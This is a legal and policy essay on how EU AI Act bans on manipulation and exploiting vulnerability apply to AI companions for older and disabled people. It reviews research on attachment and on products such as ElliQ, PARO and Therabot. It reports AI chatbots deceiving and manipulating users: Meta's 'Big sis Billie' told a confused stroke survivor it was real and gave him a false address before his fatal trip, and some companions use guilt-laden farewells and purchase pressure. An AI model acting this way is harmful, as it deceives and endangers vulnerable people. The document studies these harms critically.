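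For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and to use it more for companionship. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This fits the idea that companions displace human contact.

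It also fits the opposite explanation, that people with little company turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact and well-being in the same second survey, so the order of events is uncertain. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had dropped out, and the effects were small. After controlling for later engagement and earlier well-being, the researchers found that engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. An authority could treat the study as a reason to look for displacement in a provider's data, but not as proof of it in a particular case. None of these studies focused on older or disabled people, although separate trials have tested companions with older people.

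### The argument for a breach, and where it is weakest

Suppose a company sells a talking companion to people over 75 who live alone, some of them with early dementia. The companion remembers their stories, greets them every morning and sounds hurt when they end a conversation. The argument that it breaches the vulnerability ban runs as follows:

1. The users are susceptible to this kind of bond because of their age or disability.
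2. The design makes use of that susceptibility.
3. This substantially changes their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
5. Therefore the company has breached Article 5(1)(b).

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so a defence has to attack at least one of them.

The company can dispute the first premise by replying that everyone is susceptible to attachment. In the survey that preceded the trial by Kirk and colleagues, younger adults were more likely to have used AI for company or emotional support. But this shows who seeks out chatbots, not who would find it hardest to part with one. A person with dementia who forgets that the hurt-sounding voice belongs to a machine is susceptible in a way that most younger users are not. The company's reply is stronger in the case of a clear-minded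 woman of 82, whose loneliness may or may not be due to her age.

The second premise is hard to establish for a general companion. Its features were not made for older people and, as the experiments show, also work on younger ones. A plea to stay that works on nearly everyone seems to exploit ordinary sociability rather than old age. This objection fails against the company in the example, which chose its customers because they were old and alone. It may also fail against a general companion that learns from conversations that a user is 83 and housebound, and adapts its appeals to her circumstances. The company would not have selected her, but its system would be using her situation, and the ban protects individuals as well as groups.

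When applying the third premise, an authority should look for a gap between what the user wants and what he does. For example, he says he is going to bed but is still talking to the companion an hour later, or he cancels his subscription and then reverses the decision after the companion sends messages pleading with him to stay. The farewell experiment found a gap of this kind, though a very small one. Without such a gap, a change in how someone spends his evenings is weak evidence of distortion. A defender of older people's autonomy would point out that dog owners rearrange their whole day around an animal, and nobody concludes that the dog has undermined their free choice. On the same reasoning, a man of 80 is entitled to prefer his AI companion to the bowls club, and the ban should not be used to supervise old people's leisure.

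The objection to the fourth premise is the most serious because, if it holds, there is no harm to weigh. For a lonely person, attachment may be the benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a study in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. For a housebound user, the alternative to a companion may be no company at all, though critics tend to compare companions with a good friend. On this view, removing the product's warmth to prevent attachment would make it ineffective. In paragraph 121, the European Commission also distinguishes assistants and robots that help older people in daily life from exploitative systems.

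Companions do relieve loneliness, but most of this evidence covers short periods and shows that conversation helps, not that attachment does. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session over a week, but loneliness also declined in the control group over that week. The 2026 review mentions a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer models produced more attachment, but the month of use brought no discernible benefit.

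If the bond is the benefit, more attached users should be better off, and a provider that relies on this defence should be able to show that they are. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the average Briton did not benefit. The trial does not rule out a benefit for people with hardly any human contact, since it did not select participants for that. Even if they do benefit, the defence would cover the companion's warmth and daily greeting, but hardly its hurt tone at bedtime, which Flourish does without.

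The argument therefore succeeds only against products that are aimed at or adapt to people whose age or disability makes them susceptible, keep those people using them against their own wishes, and are likely to cause them a serious loss of sleep, money or human contact. Creating attachment is not enough on its own. The company in the example meets the first two conditions for its users with dementia, and perhaps for others. Only evidence about its users can show whether it meets the third.

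### What advertising and subscriptions reward

De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. But each depends on somewhat different behaviour. An app with advertisements earns more when people come back more often. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether someone talks for ten minutes a day or five hours, and the heavier user costs more in computing. A subscription company mainly needs people not to cancel, so it may gain more from attachment than from engagement. In-app purchases bring in more when users are generous towards the character. In Replika, the avatar stands behind the subscription offer and responds happily when the user buys it something.

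In paragraph 82, the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements, and treats this as an objective of distorting behaviour. A companion that recommends an expensive insurance policy to a man who trusts it as he would a son is therefore closer to a breach than an app that shows him the same offer in a banner. Neither ordinary advertising nor wanting to keep customers is a breach.

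The AI Accountability Lab goes further and treats the use of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence that the designer intended to increase spending, engagement and disclosure. That inference is hasty, because the team's own annotators disagreed about some of the patterns and developers often copy standard templates. An authority does not need to prove intent anyway, because a distorting effect is enough under both bans.

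Competition may get rid of clumsy manipulation, because it annoys customers, but it gives companies little reason to give up the kind that works best. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to read one of the farewells and say whether they would stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to leave was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the pretended grab of the arm, and 70 after a claim that the companion existed only for the user. After "one more thing", the reply that had kept people longest in the earlier experiment, it was 43, not measurably different from the neutral reply.

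Training can also encourage attachment. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use to train models, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run. A company that trained its companion on first impressions would make it warmer than its regular users would choose.

### When the companion changes or disappears

When users are attached to a product, the company can hurt them by changing it. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described something like grief. *CoMPASS* cites a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, which found similar grief when companies replaced one model version with another. Online communities attract the most devoted users, so these reports cannot show how common serious distress is. Even in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where participants talked for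 only a few minutes a day, sadness at parting rose, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that changes to companions need study because the relationships affect people's well-being in such different ways.

Closing a service is not exploitation in itself. A company that goes bankrupt is not using anyone's age, and Article 5 requires the harm to come from behaviour that the system has distorted. The case is different if the company uses the possibility of losing the companion to get something from a user. If the companion tells a woman with dementia that it will "die" unless she moves to a more expensive plan, the company is using both her attachment and her impairment.

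A harder case is a companion that displaced a user's friends and then shut down. The closure reveals harm that the displacement had already done, and the provider could have foreseen that harm, since companion apps often close. Rauh and colleagues also found that four of the five apps they examined reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. A provider that encourages lonely people to rely on its product but reserves that right has taken little care to prevent the harm.

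An authority faces the same difficulty when it orders a provider to remove a manipulative feature, because users may experience the corrected companion as a different person. Advance notice and a gradual change would help. The Commission's reasoning about the chatbot for smokers suggests that temporary distress is acceptable if the user is better off in the long run. That is plausible for someone who still has friends around, but the distress may last for a housebound man of 85 with no visitors, and the authority should find out beforehand who could visit him.

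## Companions for older people

Companies already make companions for people like the housebound man of 85, and public agencies and care homes pay for many of them. Researchers have tested some of these products in randomised trials, mostly in dementia care, but have rarely asked whether users become dependent on them.

### Products and their buyers

ElliQ, the tabletop companion, has a camera and a microphone. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) explain in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that its software learns a user's interests and habits, then decides when to start a conversation and what to suggest. They write that "trust" builds up between user and robot, and that it shows in how often, how regularly and how deeply the user talks to the robot. Other companies would call most of this engagement. Dor Skuler, head of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, told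 the American seniors' organisation AARP in *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* that machines can solve loneliness only if they are useful and also provide "real companionship".

Many ElliQ users pay nothing for the device. Broadbent and colleagues list 15 programmes in the United States and Canada that gave it to older people, including family clinics, visiting nurse services and New York State's Office for the Aging. By mid-2024 New York had distributed roughly 900 devices and was spending about 700,000 dollars a year on them, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). Private customers paid 50 to 60 dollars a month after a 250-dollar enrolment fee.

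PARO is a robotic baby seal from Japan that weighs two and a half kilos. It does not talk, but it responds to stroking and speech by blinking, moving its flippers and making sounds. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) write that it learns the name its user gives it and gradually becomes more affectionate, so a product can encourage attachment without using language. In the United States, PARO counts as a medical device, whereas Intuition Robotics offers ElliQ as a consumer product.

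The South Korean company Hyodol designed its Hyodol doll to simulate a grandchild. According to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, the doll reminds people to take their medicine and asks them to hold hands afterwards. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that it also asks every day about mood, pain, meals and sleep, and shares the data with guardians and local welfare centres. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* reports that the South Korean government subsidises public healthcare institutions that adopt such technology because care workers are scarce.

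Newer companions use large language models. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a study in which 25 older people in London and Osaka gave their views on such a robot. They liked the idea of company but criticised the robot's slow replies and shallow conversation, and some worried that it would replace people. A later robot using OpenAI's GPT-4o replied faster and sounded more natural, but users' ratings of its companionship barely changed.

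The company's incentives depend partly on who buys the companion. If an agency pays a fixed fee, the company has less reason to sell extras to the user, but high usage figures can help it get the contract renewed. A care home may want calmer residents, while a son abroad may want to know that his mother is up and has taken her pills. An insurer that paid for a companion would look at medical costs. These buyers don't use the companion themselves and may not notice if the user finds it hard to stop using it. A care home is a deployer, but an agency that only hands out devices is harder to classify because the older person uses the device privately at home.

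### What the trials measured

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, some of them children. Eleven trials used PARO. Of the seven outcomes with pooled results, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, agitation and delusions, improved significantly. The average effect across six trials was 0.44, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. This effect was no longer significant in five of the six analyses that each left out one trial. For agitation alone, the effect across four PARO trials with 484 people was 0.32, which could be due to chance.

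Results differ between trials. Kim and Jeon report that Moyle and colleagues found no significant difference in agitation between PARO and usual care among 271 people with dementia in Australia. In Norway, Jøranson and colleagues found less agitation and depression at follow-up. In a trial by Valentí-Soler and colleagues, people who used PARO at a day-care centre had a worse quality of life than the control group. An earlier analysis of 14 studies, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, had more favourable results for agitation, mood and social interaction but found no change in depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should supplement human care.

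Inoue and colleagues tested whether PARO helps when staff stay in the background. They randomly assigned six Japanese group homes for people with dementia to one or three hour-long sessions a week for a month. Among 85 residents, symptoms improved somewhat more with three sessions, but not significantly so. Carers' reported burden fell significantly more with three sessions than with one, by 3.3 points on a 60-point scale. No group went without PARO, and the carers who supplied the scores presumably knew how often the robot appeared. PARO's developer is a co-author, though he took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Inoue and colleagues report no harm, but staff took the seal away after every session, and neither score specifically covered distress at parting from it.

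New York's evaluation of ElliQ is weak evidence. The Office for the Aging, which runs the programme, reported the results itself. Broadbent and colleagues cite them as a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among 107 people who had the robot for at least 30 days. According to The Star, 95 per cent of users called the robots helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being, which is a much more modest and believable claim. Broadbent and colleagues mention no control group, so users might have felt better without the robot, or with regular visits from a volunteer instead.

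A separate customer survey has similar problems. Of 278 ElliQ users approached, 173 answered, and these respondents used the robot more than the non-respondents did. Eighty per cent of respondents said they felt less lonely when ElliQ was with them, and 56 per cent said it helped them connect with other people. ElliQ asked the questions itself, so users had to tell the robot whether it was helping them. Skuler co-wrote the paper, and the team acknowledges that randomised trials are still necessary.

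Results for newer companions are mixed. Zhang and Qin describe a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among the 30 who received an AI care robot. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people, a chatbot had no significant effect on isolation. In a study of Hyodol, loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but not significantly. Zhang and Qin did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed.

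Kim and Jeon did not include dependency among their seven outcomes, and Broadbent and colleagues do not list it among the topics of the ElliQ questionnaire. Inoue and colleagues did not measure it, and Zhang and Qin report no results on it. A widow in New York's programme told Fortune (2023) that, after losing her husband of 65 years, she wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. Without results on dependency from these trials, it is unclear whether accounts like hers describe comfort, dependency or some of each. Neither a provider nor an authority can cite the trials as proof of whether a companion creates dependency.

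### The Commission's examples

Paragraph 106 of the European Commission's Guidelines includes, as one of two examples of prohibited exploitation of older people, a system that exploits their reduced cognitive capacity by targeting them with scams or deceptive personalised offers likely to cause significant financial harm. Paragraph 117 adds offers of expensive medical treatments, unnecessary insurance and deceptive investment schemes, which can cause people to lose their savings, go into debt and suffer distress.

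In that paragraph, the European Commission also writes that many older people experience frustration and isolation, which a system may exploit to strengthen its manipulative effect. This supports protecting people whose loneliness comes with old age, despite the exclusion in paragraph 109. The clear-minded widow of 82 could rely on this passage, although it is mainly about cognitive decline and poor digital skills.

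The Commission's second example is a robot built to assist older people that exploits their vulnerable situation and forces them to do activities against their free choice, seriously harming their mental health. The Commission does not explain how the robot forces them. If "force" meant only physical force, the example would cover hardly any companion now on sale. ElliQ, for example, cannot move across a room, and PARO can only wave its flippers. A companion could still apply pressure by repeating a demand all afternoon, or by refusing to play music or call a relative until the user complies.

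Paragraph 121 protects personal assistants and assistive robots that help older people in daily life or improve their health and medical treatment. The Commission limits this protection to systems that do not exploit vulnerabilities, are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm and benefit people "when properly designed and used". If a care robot reminded an older woman to drink water and also sold her an investment, only the reminders would be lawful.

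### Selling upgrades to a user with early dementia

Suppose a companion tells a retired teacher with early dementia that it could remember her late husband's name and stories if she took the premium plan for 15 euros a month. Her vulnerability is due to a disability, so the ban can protect her. One clear offer would not necessarily exploit that vulnerability. But a companion's memory matters more to someone who is losing her own. A system uses her impairment if it repeats the offer until she agrees, or sells her a plan she has forgotten she already has.

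It is easy to show that her behaviour is distorted if she keeps buying things whose price she does not understand. Harm is harder to show, because 180 euros a year will seldom count as a significant loss. The ban would more plausibly apply if she had six overlapping plans, or if the companion also started selling her insurance and supplements.

If the state supplied the device, the user may also assume that everything it offers is free. A provider could reduce the risk by asking someone she has chosen to confirm each purchase. If the loss remains small, she would have to rely on consumer law.

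### "I'll be sad if you skip your exercises"

A doll that simulates a grandchild could easily say this, and an old man might get up and exercise to please it. The ban can cover him if he has dementia and believes the doll has feelings, or if isolation in old age makes its approval matter so much to him. The sentence relies on that susceptibility. An authority could also find that the sentence is a deceptive technique, because it is untrue, and that it distorts the man's behaviour, because he might not have exercised without it.

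But gentle exercise that suits his health does him good, and exploitation, as the Commission uses the term, must be harmful. The lawful chatbot for smokers in paragraph 134 uses a more troubling method, subliminal influence, for a similar purpose. The doll is therefore probably lawful under both bans, though an honest reason would be preferable.

The answer changes if the doll keeps pressing after the user refuses. A man with a painful hip may injure himself if he exercises every time the doll sounds sad. If he refuses, he may spend the day feeling that he has let a child down. The doll then begins to resemble the Commission's example of a robot that forces activities on its user. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which older people objected even to milder pressure, finding robots that took the initiative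 intrusive or patronising.

An authority should also ask who benefits. In the trial by Inoue and colleagues, the carers' burden improved significantly but the residents' symptoms did not. Less strain on carers may well help residents too, but a care home could also use a companion's sad voice to keep a restless resident in her chair. The home could then no longer defend the practice on the grounds that it benefits her health.

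### Easier company than the family

A companion AI can discourage an older user from calling relatives without ever mentioning them. Suppose a woman's companion never asks why she has stopped taking her tablets and responds enthusiastically whenever she repeats a story, while her daughter is tired and sometimes impatient. After a year, the woman might call her daughter once a month instead of every Sunday.

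If that is all that happened, the vulnerability ban probably does not apply. Being pleasant does not in itself exploit anyone's age, and she may simply prefer the companion. The loss of contact could amount to significant harm, particularly if her daughter was the one who noticed when she was ill. But an authority would struggle to show that the system undermined her free choice.

It would have a much better case if the companion told her that her daughter was too busy to talk, or responded to "I should ring Eva" by starting a quiz. If this kept her from calling because she was isolated or had memory problems, all the conditions could be met. A device that also makes video calls, as ElliQ does, may hold a record of the decline, and its provider could then have it suggest a call. Companions can also bring families closer. When the widow in Fortune's account fell at home, ElliQ heard her and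 dialled her neighbour and then her daughter.

Hyodol may also lead relatives to call less, because it sends guardians information about an older person's day. A daughter who can see on her phone that her mother has eaten and slept may feel less need to ring. The mother loses the same conversations, but Article 5(1)(b) requires the system to distort the behaviour of the vulnerable person or someone in the same group. A healthy 50-year-old daughter is not in that group, so the ban does not cover the change in her behaviour, even if her mother suffers as a result.

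### The man who went to meet a chatbot

In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey known as Bue. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on chat transcripts from his family. Bue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away.

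On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta itself had created to act as a supportive older sister. His first message was the single letter T, apparently a typing error. The chatbot's replies soon became flirtatious. Bue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role-play. When the chatbot said its feelings for him were more than sisterly, he suggested they meet first and see. It offered to visit him, and when he said he would visit instead, it claimed to live nearby.

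He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL," and later gave him a New York address, an apartment number and a door code.

On 25 March Bue packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and Linda hid his phone. The police said they could not stop him, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

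The conversation had begun with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name, next to a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Horwitz also saw Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after it, the character was still proposing dates, in this case to a Reuters reporter.

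Article 5 did not apply to Bue's conversation, which took place in New Jersey, but if he had lived in the EU, the bans would already have been in force for almost two months. The manipulation ban fits his case best. Falsely answering a sincere question about whether someone is real is a deceptive technique, and inventing an address makes the deception worse. Bue could not make an informed decision about the journey because he did not know he was talking to a chatbot, and he almost certainly would not have set out that night if he had known.

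Meta could have cited the notice and the European Commission's allowance for hallucinations in its defence. But the character made similar claims to the reporter, and the rules did not guard against such claims because they did not address them.

Meta's better defence would have been that it could not have foreseen this particular fall near a car park, which could have happened to anyone. But it could have foreseen that some users would believe an invitation and act on it, and that a confused man of 76 would be in danger on the way. An authority could also have acted against the invitations before they hurt anyone.

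It is less certain that the vulnerability ban applies. Bue's lasting impairment after the stroke could count as a disability. The chatbot flirted with other users in much the same way, which suggests that it was not using his impairment in particular. But it continued after he told it about the stroke and his confusion. His repeated questions showed that the label had not settled for him whether the chatbot was real, and the reply relied on that weakness.

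The Commission expects effective safeguards, so to comply in the EU, a provider in Meta's position would have had to stop its characters from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, and from arranging meetings that cannot take place. The characters should also have stopped flirting when a user mentioned a stroke and confusion. Reminders alone would not be enough. A New York law that Horwitz mentions requires companions to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, but Bue's conversation did start with a notice, and his whole transcript was only about a thousand words long.

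### Deception in dementia care

Bue's daughter could accept that the chatbot told her father what he wanted to hear, but asked why it had to lie. Carers of people with dementia face a version of this question daily. For example, a woman whose husband died years ago may ask where he is, and if they tell her, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that a person who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, because robots do not care about anyone. They held that people want others to care about them, and that merely believing it is not enough. They therefore considered it unethical to build companions whose benefits depend on that mistake, even if the user is happy.

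Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who work on the ethics of robotics, were less categorical. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they listed deception, infantilisation, and loss of human contact, privacy and control among the risks of robot care, but accepted that robots could also improve older people's lives. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argued that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it causes harm.

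Others defend some deception. Andreas Matthias argued in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) that it can be permissible under certain conditions, and sometimes the right thing to do. Defenders can also point to what care staff already do. In a 2006 survey by the psychologist Ian James and colleagues, almost all the staff admitted to lying to residents with dementia, usually to spare them distress.

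Much of the disagreement is about whether a false belief harms someone who can no longer remember the truth. The Sparrows' objection is powerful when a man could understand what the robot is but nobody has told him, and weaker when a woman forgets the explanation within a minute and is calm with the seal on her lap. But a carer who tells a kind lie knows the resident, can see how she reacts and can stop, whereas a companion's maker sets one policy for thousands of people it has never met. Some of them will have lucid hours in which they realise they have been deceived and feel humiliated.

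The bans are closest to the Sharkeys' later position because they cover effects as well as intentions and require harm. Anyone who shares the Sparrows' view that a comforting illusion is wrong in itself will find Article 5 too permissive.

Defenders of therapeutic deception can cite Recital 29, which protects lawful medical treatment. In paragraph 132 the Commission gives the example of subliminal techniques used in psychological treatment with the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative and in line with medical standards. A supervised PARO programme might meet these conditions. In the study by Inoue and colleagues, relatives or guardians signed the consent forms, the team also asked residents themselves where possible, and staff excluded residents who disliked the robot. A consumer companion at home is not medical treatment just because it is soothing, so its provider has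 to argue instead that it does no significant harm.

A man with dementia may believe that PARO, the robot seal, is alive. Its design encourages the belief, and his impairment makes him more likely to hold it. If he strokes it, smiles and hands it back, the ban does not apply, because the belief neither seriously distorts his behaviour nor causes significant harm. If he gives it his lunch every day and loses weight, or panics each time it is taken away to be charged, it may do both. If staff saw this and kept using the robot in the same way, the care home would share the responsibility.

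A companion that a woman mistakes for her dead husband is more dangerous than a robot seal because it can make requests of her. She may refuse to move closer to her children because she believes he is still at home, or she may follow the companion's advice about money. The Commission treats impersonation with a synthetic voice as a deceptive technique when it leads to scams and significant harm. A provider that cloned the husband's voice and let the companion answer as him would have deceived her by design. The provider's best defence would be that the voice comforts her, but it would need evidence that the voice does not also keep her waiting for him.

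It is different if she starts calling an ordinary companion by his name. The provider did not create that belief, and a blunt correction every evening could be cruel, but the companion doesn't have to confirm it. It can say that it is a machine and ask what he was like, or just ask about him if hearing that it is a machine upsets her. Many carers already divert conversations this way without lying. If she asks directly whether it is him, as Bue asked whether Billie was real, "yes" is the riskiest reply, because she may act on it while alone in the house.

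## Support and therapy chatbots for disabled people

Unlike Bue, most disabled people can reliably tell what they are talking to, and researchers have begun to ask them what they want from AI. Their answers matter because the vulnerability ban restricts products on their behalf.

### What people use and what they ask for

*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian-speaking adult with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. The user had between 600 and 850 exchanges with it in most months, mainly to ask for music. The assistant also gave reminders to take medicine, use the bathroom and put on glasses before going out. It struggled with the user's speech, so some commands worked only when simplified. Use peaked after a month with the device switched off. The user may have enjoyed the assistant or come to rely on it, but a study of one person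 cannot show which.

A social robot called Ivy prompts people with intellectual disabilities to get up, wash and take medication. In *Health Care Professionals' Experiences Regarding Facilitators of and Barriers to Sustained Use*, a care worker described a client who was proud that staff no longer had to come in with him. Another care worker no longer reminded a client to take her medicine if Ivy had already done so. That client gains control over her day but loses a short conversation with a carer. Both accounts come from staff and do not include her view of this trade-off.

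Robots for autistic people have mostly been therapy tools for children, with modest results. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* describes a trial with 69 children, aged four on average, in which 12 robot-assisted sessions worked as well as conventional therapy but no better. Kim and Jeon found an average gain in social skills across five trials with 151 autistic children, but the gain could be due to chance.

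*Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) describes an online design session with five autistic adults. They wanted a private robot that they could configure and use to rehearse difficult social situations, rather than a companion, and they valued authenticity over comfort. Five people cannot represent all autistic adults, but their answers are a reason not to assume that disabled users want warmth above all.

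People with mental illness often turn to general chatbots. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 adults in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Most used ChatGPT for support, and 16 of the 20 used a chatbot this way at least once a day. They valued typing at their own pace, not feeling judged, and getting an answer at once when the wait for a therapist might be four months. They found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. The study excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, for whom the risks may be quite different.

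The best evidence that a chatbot can treat such conditions comes from Therabot, which Dartmouth College built for the purpose. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average among users with depression. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than a waiting list, a lenient comparison because some of the benefit could come from regular attention of any kind. The team also warned that nobody has trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots for treating clinical symptoms. The result therefore does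 not apply to the ChatGPT conversations that Purohit and Heuer's interviewees relied on.

### Selling to people in distress

The European Commission gives the example, in paragraph 108 of the Guidelines, of a therapeutic chatbot that offers coping strategies to people with mental disabilities. The chatbot breaches the vulnerability ban if it exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour.

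This wording does not distinguish mental illness from intellectual disability. Suppose the chatbot recommends a 400-euro headband as a cure for low mood. A man with an intellectual disability may be unable to assess the claim or the price. A woman with long-term depression may understand both but find any promise of relief hard to refuse. The ban should protect her too, since emotional vulnerabilities count, but an authority would have to identify her hopelessness, rather than poor understanding, as the weakness that the chatbot exploits.

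Paragraph 118 of the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices describes an assistant that uses emotion recognition to support mentally disabled people in daily life, but also manipulates them into buying products with unrealistic promises. The Commission expects such purchases to cost them money and make their condition worse. For example, a woman might spend 400 euros on a headband the assistant recommended. Losing that money might not be significant harm for everyone, but the harm would be much more serious if she stopped taking her medication because she trusted the headband.

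Emotion recognition lets the assistant make its offer when she is least able to refuse. The assistant could also use the same reading of her voice to suggest calling a friend, so detecting distress does not in itself make the product unlawful. A text chatbot does not need emotion recognition, because users describe their distress to it. One man told Purohit and Heuer that he had withheld information from his therapist but felt able to share it with ChatGPT, which he knew would not judge him. A company that wanted to sell to such users would have unusually good information about when and how to do it.

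The European Commission does not regard a product as exploitative just because disabled people cannot use it, since such a product does not target their vulnerabilities. An assistant that fails to understand someone with Down syndrome does not use the impairment to get anything from them. The user in Senette's study had to simplify a request for music, but that hardly distorts free choice. If poor accessibility were enough, many voice assistants would breach Article 5. The proper remedy is accessibility law, where it covers the product. The assessment changes if the provider knowingly profits from the barrier, as with the blind user who cannot find the button to cancel her subscription.

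### Treatment and consent

Recital 29 of the AI Act makes an exception for lawful medical treatment because some treatments work by influencing patients in ways that would be suspect elsewhere. Under paragraph 132 of the Guidelines, the treatment must comply with applicable law and medical standards, including the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative.

The applicable law would include rules on medical devices, patients' rights and personal data. Medical standards presumably require evidence that the treatment works and a professional responsible for it. Explicit consent should cover the technique itself, so accepting an app's terms of use would hardly be enough.

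Many treatments do not need this exception, because neither ban covers a treatment that helps without causing significant harm. The exception matters for treatments that put patients under strain, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who fears contamination may touch a door handle and then not wash her hands, and her distress can be intense before it subsides. A chatbot that guided her through this would deliberately provoke her anxiety, and could do significant harm if the therapy went badly. The exception would protect a properly supervised version, but it appears in a recital, which guides the interpretation of Article 5 and cannot override it.

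Paragraph 132 accepts the consent of the individual or a legal representative, but it does not address what happens when they disagree. Suppose a man of 30 with an intellectual disability eats too much sugar. His doctor recommends a chatbot that gives dietary advice and also shows him images too briefly for him to notice, in order to put him off sweet food. His sister, who is his legal guardian, consents. He understands that the images would influence him without his noticing, and he says no. Read literally, paragraph 132 is satisfied by his sister's consent.

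Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports the man. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. Under guardianship, his sister can decide for him. In supported decision-making, someone he trusts would instead explain the chatbot in plain words, perhaps show him the images slowed down, and help him express his own decision.

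In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention called on states to replace such substitute decisions with support. Some states disagree, including Ireland and the Netherlands, which declared when they ratified the Convention that they understand it to allow substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances. The law that applies to the man therefore depends partly on where he lives.

The better view is that the exception does not cover the chatbot if he understands the technique and refuses it, even if his sister consents. The EU has joined the Convention, so courts have to interpret EU legislation consistently with it where the wording allows. A guardian's consent would still matter for someone who cannot express a view even with support, and the guardian should follow the best interpretation of what that person would want. Researchers already go further than paragraph 132. Senette,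 for example, obtained consent from both the user and a carer.

Losing the exception would not automatically make the chatbot illegal. The man's refusal would help to show that the technique is manipulative, since in paragraph 130 the European Commission accepts subliminal language teaching only if the learner can freely choose whether to use it. But an authority would also have to show significant harm, which would be hard if he only ate less sugar. The Commission's reasoning about the chatbot for smokers would favour the provider. The man would have to rely mainly on national law about consent to treatment. Article 5 does not prohibit influence just because a person has refused it, which is a serious gap for people whose refusals others often overrule.

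### Medical device or wellness product

A provider's claims about its chatbot also determine whether medical device law applies. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, explain that software is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745 if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease. The definition also covers compensating for a disability, so some daily-living assistants might qualify. In doubtful cases, the Court of Justice gives decisive weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. A chatbot offered as a treatment for anxiety could therefore be a medical device, while a "wellness" chatbot that gives identical advice about panic attacks could fall outside device law.

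Providers have good reason to market companions as wellness products rather than medical devices. According to Gennari and Palmieri, a companion marketed as a medical device would belong to the highest risk class if its manufacturer could not rule out its contributing to a death. An independent body would have to assess it, and the manufacturer would have to submit a safety report every year.

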